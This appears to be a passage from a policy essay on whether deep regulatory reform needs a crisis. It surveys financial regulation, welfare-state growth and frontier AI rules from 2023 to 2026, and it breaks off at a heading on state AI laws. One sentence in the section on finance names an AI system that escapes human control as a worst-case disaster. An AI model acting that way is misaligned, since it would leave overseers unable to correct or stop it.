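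Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law* describes how a group of bankers and a Treasury official met in secret on Jekyll Island, Georgia, in 1910 to draft a plan. It led to a bill that gave the government six of the 46 seats on the governing board. The Democrats campaigned against the bill, won the 1912 election and wrote a version with a board of presidential appointees, which President Wilson signed in December 1913. *Origins of the Federal Reserve System* treats the 1907 panic as the immediate cause, but the Act came six years later, just outside the five-year limit. Its mark is "threatened crisis" because fear of another panic was still a reason for it.

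The crash of 1929 is a clearer case. About 9,000 American banks failed over the next four years. In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance, made companies that sold securities to the public disclose their finances, and passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banks from firms that sell securities. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets. Much of this had been proposed before the crash. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for deposit insurance since 1886, and a House committee had recommended disclosure rules for stock exchanges in 1913.

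Well over 2,000 banks and savings institutions failed between 1984 and 1991. Congress responded with several laws, including one in 1991 that normally requires regulators to take over a bank within 90 days if its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Congress wrote this rule because regulators had kept hopeless institutions open for years.

The energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after falsifying their accounts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put a public board in charge of auditors, who had largely supervised themselves. A congressman had proposed a similar regulator in 1978. Regulation has also followed crises in other countries. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* mentions Britain's company law of 1844, which followed widespread bankruptcies, and China's securities regulator, which the government created after investors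 rioted in Shenzhen in 1992.

The usual explanation for why financial reform is hard without a crisis is Olson's account of vested interests. The Atlanta Fed, in *Notes from the Vault*, adds that most voters find financial rules arcane. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that a crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the scattered investors who would gain from reform.

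Financial failures don't always lead to major reform. In 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after one trader lost huge sums on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Several American public bodies had also recently lost money on derivatives, and Congress was considering bills to regulate these contracts. But the Barings collapse hurt few people beyond the bank's owners and staff, interest rates fell, many of the losing contracts recovered, and Congress passed no broad derivatives law.

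### The international line

In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the working day. Banks that had already paid it German marks were due dollars in New York, where it was still morning, and never received them. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries had set up the Basel Committee. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee agreed in 1975 how countries should share the supervision of banks' foreign branches. Its standards have force only where national authorities adopt them.

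The Basel Committee's main concern in the 1980s was bank capital. Latin American governments were struggling to repay their loans, and the capital of the big lenders was shrinking. But a country that raised requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. The United States and Britain agreed on a common standard in 1987 and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. In 1988 the committee adopted Basel I, which required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

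Countries racing to develop AI face a similar problem, so Basel I is an encouraging precedent. But the two countries that moved first, the United States and Britain, were allies, and they controlled access to the New York and London markets, which every large bank needed.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 led to the G20 group of large economies and the Financial Stability Forum, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Both already existed when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Governments then strengthened the Forum and renamed it the Financial Stability Board, and the Basel Committee published its new standards, Basel III, in December 2010. Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice to prepare early partly on this case.

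### What governments built in calm years

States regulated securities before the federal laws of 1933. In Kansas, the banking commissioner, Joseph Dolley, believed that sellers of worthless shares were taking $1 million to $3 million a year from residents. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, Dolley once asked an audience to stand if they had not been swindled, and one person stood. Legislators introduced a bill in February 1911, and the governor signed it in March. It required sellers to register and allowed the commissioner to refuse them. Dolley approved 48 of the first 700 or so applications.

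A local fraud scandal, rather than a crash, prompted the law. Nearly half the states copied it within three years, and 47 of the 48 had a securities law by 1931. *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* finds that states with strong progressive lobbies were more likely to adopt one, while the presence of many small banks influenced how strict it was. Small banks competed with share salesmen for people's savings, and stricter laws raised their profits. The reform therefore had the support of an organised group whose interests differed somewhat from the public's. The state laws did little to prevent the losses of 1929, partly because sellers could send offers by post from another state.

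Bank examination also developed in steps. New York began regular inspections in 1829, when many banks' charters were about to expire and the legislature could make inspection a condition of renewal. Congress created a federal examiner in 1863, mainly as part of a plan to finance the Civil War. In 1966, with no banking crisis under way, Congress gave federal regulators stronger powers to enforce their orders.

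Central bank independence spread quickly in the 1990s. High inflation had built support for it in some countries, and the Maastricht Treaty required it of countries that wanted the euro. Within a week of winning the 1997 election, Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. A Conservative chancellor had proposed something similar in 1988. Britain had suffered a currency crisis in 1992, but ministers mainly defended the change by arguing that politicians should not set rates with the next election in mind.

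Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, studied the 25 most important federal banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Even in finance, most of these laws (fifteen) passed outside crisis periods, meaning banking crises and the two years after them. The other ten passed within crisis periods, which cover 21 of the 84 years. Congress therefore passed an important banking law about once every two years in crisis periods and once every four years otherwise.

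However, several of the laws passed without a crisis gave banks more freedom, including the 1999 law that ended the Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking. Romano also counted binding words such as "shall" and "must", and found an average of 1,220 per law in the crisis laws and 339 in the others.

Agencies can also tighten rules without a new law. Between 1961 and 1976, the number of binding words in federal banking regulations grew by about 10 per cent a year, almost as fast as after 2008, though Congress passed only one important banking law in that time. Creating an agency with broad powers may require a crisis, but the agency can then do a lot without one.

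### How the rules decay

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "regulatory sine curve" in which a crisis produces strict laws, the public loses interest, and the industry then gradually weakens the laws. The American laws of the 1930s lasted about fifty years before serious erosion began, while those passed after the 2008 crisis lasted only a few years.

In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) examined ten famous financial booms and crashes since 1720 and found that governments generally loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them afterwards. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 restricted the founding of companies until Parliament repealed it in 1825, at the height of another bubble. In the United States, financial regulators' staff numbers fell almost continuously from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s. Sweden in the 1990s fits the pattern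 least, which Dagher tentatively attributes to low corruption and strong institutions.

Dagher chose only episodes that ended in a spectacular crash, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules without one. Khawar partly fills this gap with an index of American bank regulation built from old newspapers. Deregulation tended to come five to ten years before a banking crisis, and it helped predict crises even after accounting for growth in lending. Newspapers consistently reported deregulation as good news.

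Glass-Steagall lost force while its text stayed the same. Funk and Hirschman (2014), in *Derivatives and Deregulation*, attribute part of this loss to swaps, which fell between the categories that regulators used. Suppose a company wants to borrow at a fixed rate. It would once have sold bonds through a securities firm. A bank could instead lend it the money at the market rate and add a swap, in which the company pays the bank a fixed 6 per cent and the bank pays the company the market rate. The market-rate payments cancel, so the company pays a fixed rate, as it would on a bond.

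| Market rate | Paid on the loan | Paid on the swap | Received on the swap | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 9% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 6% |

A company can pay a bank 600,000 dollars a year whatever happens, just as if it had issued a bond, without the bank selling a security. In *Did the Repeal of Glass-Steagall Lead to a Financial Crisis?*, Russell Funk told the Carlson School of Management that rules nobody updates can end up having the opposite effect from what their framers intended. AI laws that regulate the "release" of a model could drift in the same way, because a company can use a powerful model internally without releasing it.

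The legal scholar Paul Mahoney thinks such changes had made Glass-Steagall a dead letter by 1999. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Was Glass-Steagall's Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (2018) replies that its fall was avoidable, because the industry attacked the law with help from federal agencies and courts. The reply seems right about the later years. In 1987 Federal Reserve officials chose to let banks' affiliates earn up to 5 per cent of their revenue from otherwise forbidden securities business, and by 1996 they had raised the limit to 25 per cent.

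### Are crisis laws too hasty?

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano accepts that major American financial laws follow crises and thinks this is a problem, because legislators act before anyone knows what went wrong and reach for ready-made solutions that may not fit. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that the American system makes these laws hard to repeal, so the mistakes stay. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013), Romano's remedy is to give crisis laws an expiry date and formally review them in calmer conditions.

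Coffee replies that investors are so badly organised that a law passed in a crisis is often the only one they will get, and that lawmakers usually correct its flaws quickly. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls. Regulators relaxed the audit requirement for smaller companies within a few years, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012.

Calm preparation does not guarantee a good rule either. The Basel Committee spent almost six years on Basel II, which it published in 2004 after consulting banks and supervisors around the world. Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate their risks, if supervisors approved. A bank needs capital of 8 for loans of 100 with a 100 per cent risk weight. If its own model cuts the weight to 20 per cent, it needs only 1.6, and a loss of 2 would wipe that out. Banks entered the 2008 crisis with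 too little capital, and many people stopped trusting their reported capital ratios. Basel III added a minimum capital requirement of 3 per cent of all assets, regardless of the models' results.

Romano and Coffee give opposite advice because they disagree about what happens to a crisis law afterwards. An expiry date is useful if bad rules are hard to remove, as Romano argues. But if the industry weakens good rules over time, as Coffee argues, an expiry date makes them easier to end, since the industry only has to block renewal. Romano's data show binding words such as "shall" rising over almost a century with only short dips, which counts against Coffee's sine curve. But word counts miss much of what Coffee describes. When Congress raised the size at which banks face the strictest rules from 50 billion dollars to 250 billion, it freed dozens of banks from those rules without necessarily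 changing how often "shall" appeared in them.

An expiry date suits a trial adopted in calm years better than a law adopted after a disaster, because it helps the trial win its first vote. After a disaster the votes are already there, and the danger is that support will have faded by the time the law needs renewal.

### 2008 as a worked case

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the 2008 crisis. Most of it extended the powers of existing agencies or adopted earlier proposals.

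| Subject | Before the crisis | Added in 2009–10 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Three federal agencies examined them | Yearly stress tests, and stricter rules above 50 billion dollars in assets | Congress raised the threshold to 250 billion in 2018 |
| Failing firms | The deposit insurer could take over a bank, but not Lehman or the insurance company AIG | A power to wind up any large financial firm | Still unused a decade later |
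| Consumer loans | Several agencies shared the task; the law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed a single one in 2007 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Opponents cut back its work |
| Banks' trading for their own profit | No general ban | The "Volcker rule" against most of it | Regulators loosened it |
| Swaps | A regulator raised the idea of rules in 1998; Congress ruled most of them out in 2000 | Reporting, and clearing through central bodies | Banks moved some trades to foreign subsidiaries |
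| Bankers' pay | No general limits | An order to regulators to write some | Regulators had adopted none by 2018 |
| International standards | The Basel Committee and Financial Stability Forum | Basel III and the Financial Stability Board | US agencies dropped a 2023 plan for the last part |

Factors other than the crisis also shaped what passed. *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the University of Sheffield, argues that the many veto points in American lawmaking prevented a more ambitious bill, and that the consumer bureau was approved because financial firms were too divided to oppose it effectively.

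Coffee thinks the retreat came quickly because the public never clearly knew whom to blame. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, nobody would have dared propose repealing the rules on mutual funds, but few voters care about the size at which a bank counts as dangerous. Looser rules can also make credit easier to get, which most people like. European governments reformed more slowly and had undone much less by 2018. Coffee thinks this is because no single party could take control of the EU.

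Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, so it would have faced the stricter rules under the original threshold. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements that summer, but in March 2026 they rescinded the proposal and issued a new one, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports with approval.

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) changed its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession. It wants to make the tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the vote was 6 to 1, and that the Fed will average results over two years and invite comments on its scenarios and models each year. If a bank's estimated loss rises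 from 2 per cent to 6, the average is 4, so the bank gets extra time before the full requirement applies.

Most of these retreats changed the numbers in the rules, while the transfers of authority held up better. The consumer bureau, the power to wind up firms and the stress tests all survived the first wave of deregulation. Coffee, though pessimistic, judges the rules that remained in 2018 clearly better than those before the crisis.

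### The record

The years again run from the first serious proposal, and several starting dates are approximate.

| Reform | Mark | Years | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State securities laws, from 1911 | Warning (borderline: none) | 1 | Congress overrode many of their powers in 1996 |
| Federal Reserve, 1913 | Threatened crisis (borderline: crisis) | 3 | None |
| Federal deposit insurance, 1933 | Crisis | 47 | None |
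| Glass-Steagall separation, 1933 | Crisis | 3 | Eroded from the 1980s, repealed in 1999 |
| Federal securities laws, 1933–34 | Crisis | 20 | Partly relaxed from the 1980s |
| Stronger powers for bank regulators, 1966 | None | Unclear | None |
| Basel Committee, 1974 (borderline deep) | Crisis | Under 1 | None |
| Basel I, 1988 | Crisis | 1 | Replaced by Basel II |
| Compulsory action against weak banks, 1991 | Crisis | 3 | None |
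| Bank of England control of interest rates, 1997 | None | 9 | None |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Crisis | 24 | Trimmed for smaller companies |
| Basel II, 2004 (borderline deep) | None | 5 | Tightened after 2008 |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Crisis | 3 for the consumer bureau | Partly reversed from 2018 |
| Basel III, 2010 | Crisis | 1 | Incomplete in the United States |

Nine of the fourteen financial laws followed a crisis, compared with two of the thirteen constitutional reforms. The list over-represents famous laws, which usually follow a crisis, so Romano's wider count is a better guide to how often Congress acts in calm years.

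### Is finance special?

Financial failures happen often enough for countries to learn from them. They hurt many people at once, the losses are easy to count in money, and the country survives to pass a law afterwards. Regulators who already understand the industry can also be given new powers.

Some AI failures would share these features. AI-assisted fraud is common and its victims know they have lost money, like the people Dolley wanted to protect. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a scenario in which several major AI providers fail at once and take down the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depend on them. That would resemble a banking panic, and governments would probably respond with rules on backup systems and on how far essential services may rely on one supplier. A cyberattack that harms only one company is closer to Barings.

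The worst AI disasters, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes human control, would not let governments learn from repeated, recoverable failures, as they have with banks.

Crisis laws also tend to address the failure that has just happened. Congress insured deposits after bank runs and regulated auditors after accounting frauds. A wave of AI fraud or a long outage could therefore lead to many new laws without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. The closer precedents for that power are measures adopted without a crisis, such as the inspections New York required when bank charters came up for renewal, or the rules that agencies wrote in the 1960s under powers they already had.

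## Welfare states with and without crisis

The laws that created public pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits were deep reforms, but for decades these programmes cost very little. In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert measures public spending on health, old age, unemployment, families and housing, but not education, as a percentage of national income.

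| Country | 1900 | 1930 | 1950 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 15.6 |
| France | 0.6 | 1.1 | 11.3 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Germany | 0.6 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| Sweden | 0.9 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 12.8 |

No country passed 20 per cent, Lindert's threshold for a welfare state, before the 1960s. Most of the growth came between the 1930s and the 1980s, a period that includes the Depression and the Second World War but also about three decades of peace and rising incomes in the West.

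### Three beginnings

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, banned socialist organisations in 1878, but workers kept voting for socialists. He then persuaded parliament to adopt compulsory insurance against sickness (1883), accidents (1884), and old age and disability (1889). He hoped that workers who expected a pension from the state would have less reason to overthrow it. No disaster had happened, so this case counts as a "threatened crisis". The insurance did not stop the socialists from winning more votes than any other party in 1890, but it has lasted ever since.

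Britain began building its welfare state without a disaster to prompt it. In 1908 Parliament gave poor people over 70 a pension of up to five shillings a week out of general taxation, 17 years after the social researcher Charles Booth had proposed a state pension. The House of Lords rejected the 1909 budget, which was partly meant to pay for the pensions. The National Insurance Act of 1911 insured most manual workers against sickness and about 2.25 million of them, in trades such as shipbuilding, against unemployment. The Liberal government was competing with the new Labour Party for workers' votes, and some politicians worried about the poor health of recruits in the Boer War, which had ended in 1902.

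The United States had no national welfare system until Congress passed the Social Security Act of 1935, during the Depression. The Act followed a crisis, but the public was demanding something quite different from what became its most important part.

### How American Social Security grew

In *Policymaking as Political Constraint*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2010) describes the pension plan President Roosevelt wanted in 1935. More than a million people had joined the Townsend movement, which called for a pension of 200 dollars a month for everyone over 60. Roosevelt instead wanted workers and employers to pay for pensions through a payroll tax starting in 1937. The first pensions would come in 1942, and people who were already old would get nothing. He feared that later politicians would raise pensions to win votes. Under his plan, they would have to raise a visible tax each time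 they did.

Few members of Congress liked this plan. Roosevelt put it in the same bill as unemployment insurance and Old Age Assistance, which immediately gave the states money for the elderly poor. Opponents tried to strip out the insurance pensions, but Roosevelt's large majority kept the bill together. The Depression built support for immediate relief, and the pensions passed with it, much as Rodrik's tariff cut could pass in a package that also ended hyperinflation.

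The pensions then nearly failed. Berkowitz, in *The Transformation of Social Security*, writes that the programme needed three starts between 1935 and 1950. Roosevelt had planned to build up a large reserve to pay for future pensions. Conservatives thought the reserve would tempt politicians to spend it, while the left wanted benefits sooner, and shrinking the reserve could satisfy both. In 1939 Congress added benefits for widows and children, brought the first pensions forward to 1940 and delayed a tax rise. It delayed tax rises seven times in the 1940s.

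Meanwhile prices rose by about 70 per cent, and Congress did not raise the insurance pensions to match. By the end of the 1940s, Old Age Assistance, which Roosevelt had added to win votes, was replacing the insurance programme he cared about. The average assistance payment was 60 per cent higher than the average insurance pension, and more people received assistance.

In 1950, without a disaster to prompt them, the chairmen of the tax committees in Congress expanded the programme. They were fiscal conservatives who preferred a programme with its own tax to one that drew on the general budget. Their law covered ten million more workers, roughly doubled pensions and paid newly covered retirees who had contributed nothing. It also required Congress to keep the programme solvent according to a 75-year forecast. House members could not amend the bill on the floor, so they had to accept the tax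 rises to get the pensions.

Later steps came more easily. Between 1952 and 1972 Congress raised pensions eight times, by a combined 150 per cent before adjusting for inflation. Disability insurance began with a 1954 law that only protected the pension rights of workers who became disabled. In 1956 Congress added cash payments for disabled workers aged 50 to 64, which the Senate approved by 47 votes to 45. Congress dropped the minimum age in 1960, and in 1965 it created Medicare, which provides health insurance for people over 65.

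In 1972 Congress tied pensions to prices, so they would rise with inflation without a new vote each time. Without any increases, a pension of 100 dollars buys only about half as much after 14 years of 5 per cent inflation. But the first formula contained an error, which together with high unemployment and falling birth rates pushed the programme towards insolvency. Congress raised payroll taxes sharply in 1977 and agreed in 1983 to raise the retirement age gradually.

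Derthick (1979), in *Policymaking for Social Security*, credits this growth to a small group of men and women who shaped the programme over decades. Jacobs thinks this overstates their control, because conservatives and the left kept fighting over the financing rules and each side managed to use the other's rules for its own ends. Jacobs seems right about the years up to 1950, but Derthick's account fits the next two decades better, when committed opponents had little influence.

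### Steps in American Medicaid and Swedish pensions

Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, also dates from 1965. Presidents Reagan and Bush wanted to restrain social spending in the 1980s, yet Congress extended Medicaid to more pregnant women and children almost every year from 1984 to 1990. Early laws allowed states to cover a new group, and later ones required it. The 1990 law covered poor children aged six and over born after 30 September 1983. One more age group qualified each year until the law covered all poor children under 19 in 2002, with no further vote in Congress. A law can therefore schedule a reform to keep expanding after its sponsors have left office.

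Sweden's supplementary pension of 1959 was adopted in a single large step, and nearly failed. The Social Democrats wanted a compulsory pension linked to earnings, on top of the basic one. In a 1957 referendum with three options, their proposal came first with about 46 per cent. The governing coalition broke up over the issue, the government called an early election, and parliament passed the pension by 115 votes to 114 after one Liberal abstained. As in Britain in 1910, the pressure came from a party willing to risk losing office.

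### The evidence that war built the welfare state

*Warfare and Welfare* (Obinger, Petersen and Starke, 2018) collects evidence that the mass wars of the twentieth century drove the growth of welfare states. War leaves many people in need of help. After the First World War, Germany had 1.5 million disabled veterans, half a million war widows and almost two million orphans, and spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans, according to ScienceNordic's *Warfare spurred on the welfare state in the 20th century*.

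Obinger and Schmitt (2018), in *The legacy of World War II on social spending in the Western world*, compared 18 countries using an index of how badly each had suffered in the war. A country one unit higher on the index spent about an extra 1.14 per cent of its national income on social programmes, when the average was 8.5 per cent. The effect was strongest in countries where fighting took place and almost absent in neutral ones. It faded after about 25 years, partly because war widows and veterans died.

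The wars also affected when governments created programmes. In *War and the adoption of family allowances* (2024), Obinger and Schmitt found that the odds of a country introducing these payments were more than six times higher during the Second World War and the three years after it than in other years. The timing mattered more than how much a country had suffered. Neutral countries followed the same pattern although they largely escaped destruction, so destruction alone cannot explain it. They may have been responding to wartime shortages and falling birth rates, or copying their neighbours. Across four kinds of programme, *World war and welfare legislation in western countries* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2019) found that the two wars explained the timing of major laws better than a country's wealth or type of government.

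*Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State* (Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf, 2022) shows that many countries also created their first labour or welfare ministry during or just after the First World War. Some effects of war took longer than the five-year rule allows. *The Impact of War on Welfare State Development in Germany* (2018) traces the country's 1927 unemployment insurance partly to the recognition trade unions gained during the war, though the law passed in a fairly calm year.

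Britain's Beveridge report of 1942 is the best-known example. William Beveridge, a former civil servant, proposed a single system of social insurance for the whole population, along with family allowances and a national health service. He wrote that the war was "a time for revolutions, not for patching". Labour won the 1945 election and passed the main laws in 1946. ScienceNordic's article, however, agrees with the historian David Edgerton that the wartime origin of the British welfare state is largely a myth. The main addition of the 1940s was the health service. The war explains that service well, though official advisers had first outlined it in 1920. Much of the rest of Beveridge's plan extended the national insurance law of 1911.

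War also led countries to tax the rich more heavily. The political scientist Kenneth Scheve says in Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* that no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. Countries that raised mass armies then increased their rates sharply. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich* that voters support heavy taxes on the rich when these make up for other unfair treatment by the government. If a state sends poor men to fight while factory owners profit from the war, taxing the owners looks like fair compensation. This argument lost force as people forgot the wars. Dorr and Shin (2021) add in *War, inequality, and taxation* that war raises these taxes only where the rich lack the resources to prevent it.

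These taxes explain less about the welfare state than they might seem to. Lindert (2006) points out in *What Has Happened to the Inefficient Welfare State* that countries with large welfare states do not tax companies and wealth more heavily than the United States does. They raise the extra money mainly by taxing wages and consumption, so the workers who benefit also pay much of the cost.

### War, ageing and votes

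Lindert's spending figures give a rough idea of how much of the growth came with the war. Britain's social spending rose by 12.9 percentage points between 1930 and 1980, and 64 per cent of that rise had happened by 1950. Spending in neutral Sweden rose by 22.2 points, with only 27 per cent of the rise by 1950. In the United States, spending had reached 6.2 per cent in 1940, slightly more than in 1950, so its early growth followed the Depression. War seems to have brought spending forward in the countries that fought, and Sweden later overtook them without going to war.

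Lindert (2004), in *Explaining the Rise of Social Transfers Since 1880*, gives democracy the largest role, followed by ageing, rising incomes, international trade and the sympathy that middle-income voters feel for the poor. The history of English poor relief supports this emphasis on democracy. Parliament cut relief in 1834, when the people who lost it could not vote, and its cost fell from 2.7 per cent of national income in 1820 to 1.1 per cent in 1840.

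Ageing alone explains only a small part of the growth in Britain's pension spending. In 1910 Britain spent 0.38 per cent of its national income on pensions, and 5.7 per cent of its people were 65 or older. By 2010 the share of older people was 16.2 per cent. If spending per older person had stayed the same relative to average income, pensions would have cost 0.38 × 16.2 / 5.7, or about 1.1 per cent of national income. They actually cost 6.5 per cent, because spending per older person had grown about sixfold relative to average income. Governments chose to be more generous, though having more elderly voters probably encouraged them.

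The effects of war and democracy are hard to separate, since Britain gave most women and the poorest men the vote at the end of the First World War. War seems to explain much of the timing of new programmes and the differences in spending up to the 1960s, while votes and rising incomes seem to better explain why spending kept growing for decades afterwards. The war evidence is therefore a serious objection to the claim that welfare states grew only in small, calm steps, but it does not show that they needed a war to grow.

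### Where the steps stopped

American reformers have failed to win national health insurance for a century. State campaigns had failed by 1920. Roosevelt left it out of the 1935 Social Security Act because he feared that doctors' opposition would defeat the whole bill. Congress later rejected or ignored plans from Truman, Nixon and Clinton.

Lindert blames two partial measures. During the Second World War the government limited wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance, and by 1954 tax law and court decisions had tied insurance firmly to jobs. Medicare then covered the elderly and raised demand for treatment without controlling prices, which made care less affordable for everyone younger. Employers, insurers and insured workers had planned around the existing system, and many people who already had insurance thought they had more to lose than to gain from a new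 one.

Canada also moved in steps, but each step covered everyone in one province for one service. Saskatchewan gave all its residents hospital insurance in 1947 and added doctors' services in 1962. Other provinces followed with federal money. No large group therefore had good insurance of its own that gave it a reason to oppose the next step. The United States instead insured separate groups, starting with those that had the most political influence. When Lindert suggested in 2006 that American states might lead as the provinces had, Massachusetts had just passed a law to insure nearly all its residents. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 copied much of that law but still left millions uninsured.

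Programmes can also weaken through drift, without any change to their rules. The political scientist Jacob Hacker argued in 2004 that this had happened across the American welfare state. Conservatives rarely managed to repeal the big programmes, but families faced growing risks that the programmes did not cover. Employers dropped health insurance or replaced guaranteed pensions with savings accounts, which leave workers to bear any investment losses. Opponents of new protection only had to block updates, which is much easier in Congress than passing a repeal. Spending figures can miss this decline, because a programme may cost as much as ever while covering a smaller share of the risks people face.

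### The record and the people who defended it

The table counts years as before, and several starting dates are approximate.

| Reform | Mark | Years | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: social insurance, 1883–89 | Threatened crisis | 2 to 8 | None |
| Britain: old-age pensions, 1908 | None | 17 | None |
| Britain: national insurance, 1911 | None | 3 | None |
| US: Social Security Act, 1935 | Crisis | About 25 | None |
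| US: survivors' benefits, 1939 | None (borderline: crisis) | 1 | None |
| Britain: national insurance for all and the health service, 1946 | Crisis | 4 for insurance, 26 for health | None |
| US: extension of Social Security, 1950 | None | 2 | None |
| US: disability insurance, 1956 | None | 8 | None |
| Sweden: supplementary pension, 1959 | None | 9 | Replaced by a less generous system in the 1990s |
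| US: Medicare, 1965 | None | 13 | None |
| US: indexed pensions, 1972 (borderline deep) | None | 3 | Formula corrected in 1977 |
| US: Medicaid extensions, 1984–90 | None | 7 | None |
| US: Affordable Care Act, 2010 | None (borderline: crisis) | 17 | Penalty for lacking insurance cut to zero in 2017 |

Ten of the thirteen are marked "none", but five of them were additions to one American programme that began in a crisis. The British laws of 1908 and 1911 and the Swedish pension are better evidence that governments can create a new entitlement without a crisis.

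Few of these reforms suffered a serious reversal, a better record than that of the financial laws. Pierson (1992) explains that a programme can become harder to remove once it exists because it changes the politics that produced it. American workers who had paid the payroll tax for years believed they had earned their Social Security pensions. When President Reagan proposed cuts in the early 1980s, defenders could call them a broken promise. President George W. Bush's plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts failed in 2005. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) describe how loyalty grew in the same way among people covered by Medicare.

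Officials mattered as much as beneficiaries when the insurance programme had little support. In the 1940s most workers had not yet received a pension, and administrators and committee chairmen kept the programme going. Jacobs stresses that the chairmen did so by giving up parts of Roosevelt's design, including the large reserve. Later, the same officials had a strong argument for each new extension because millions of people were drawing pensions.

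Few AI rules would pay people a monthly benefit. A testing requirement would probably have to rely at first on political support from the agency that runs it and the firms that sell tests, so its early years would resemble Social Security in the 1940s more than in the 1960s.

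## AI rules adopted from 2023 to 2026

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of a war or a wave of bank failures, so if deep reform needs a crisis, every rule that governments have adopted for frontier AI since 2023 should be shallow. Most are shallow. They mainly require companies to disclose information, and politicians who wanted stronger rules usually failed to get them. But the EU gave its Commission real power over developers, and in 2026 the White House began to influence who could use new American models, without any new law.

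### Bletchley and the order of 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test models. The summit was a response to a warning only loosely, because no single event prompted it.

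The declaration was not binding, and the institutes could test only what companies agreed to show them. Both institutes still exist under new names, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the new names as a sign that safety had become a lower priority. CAISI's work still grew, and by June 2026 it had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Supporters of building institutions early would cite CAISI, because a small office survived the arrival of a hostile government and was in place when that government's attitude shifted.

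President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. Using an old law for this new purpose was an example of conversion. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Presidents can quickly issue executive orders and revoke their predecessors' orders because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

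### The EU AI Act and its amendment

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This is a deep reform because it gave a public body authority over companies that nobody had overseen on these questions. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU rules also give some protection against drift, because the Commission can designate a smaller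 model if it poses a similar risk, while American state laws mostly apply above a fixed amount of training computation.

No disaster prompted the EU AI Act, so it is the best counterexample from AI to the claim that deep reform needs a crisis. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so European politicians were mainly regulating other countries' companies, and France and Germany pressed for weaker rules where their own companies were affected. The Act's powers could also go unused, as the American power to wind up large financial firms did for a decade.

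The EU has already delayed part of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The main duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies gained 16 months. Capoccia's warning about who controls the timing of a reform applies here, because legislators wrote the dates into the Act and then moved them.

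The postponement mostly affects uses such as hiring and lending. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission explains in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Legislators could add the new ban to an existing law even as they postponed older duties in it.

### What passed in California, New York and Illinois

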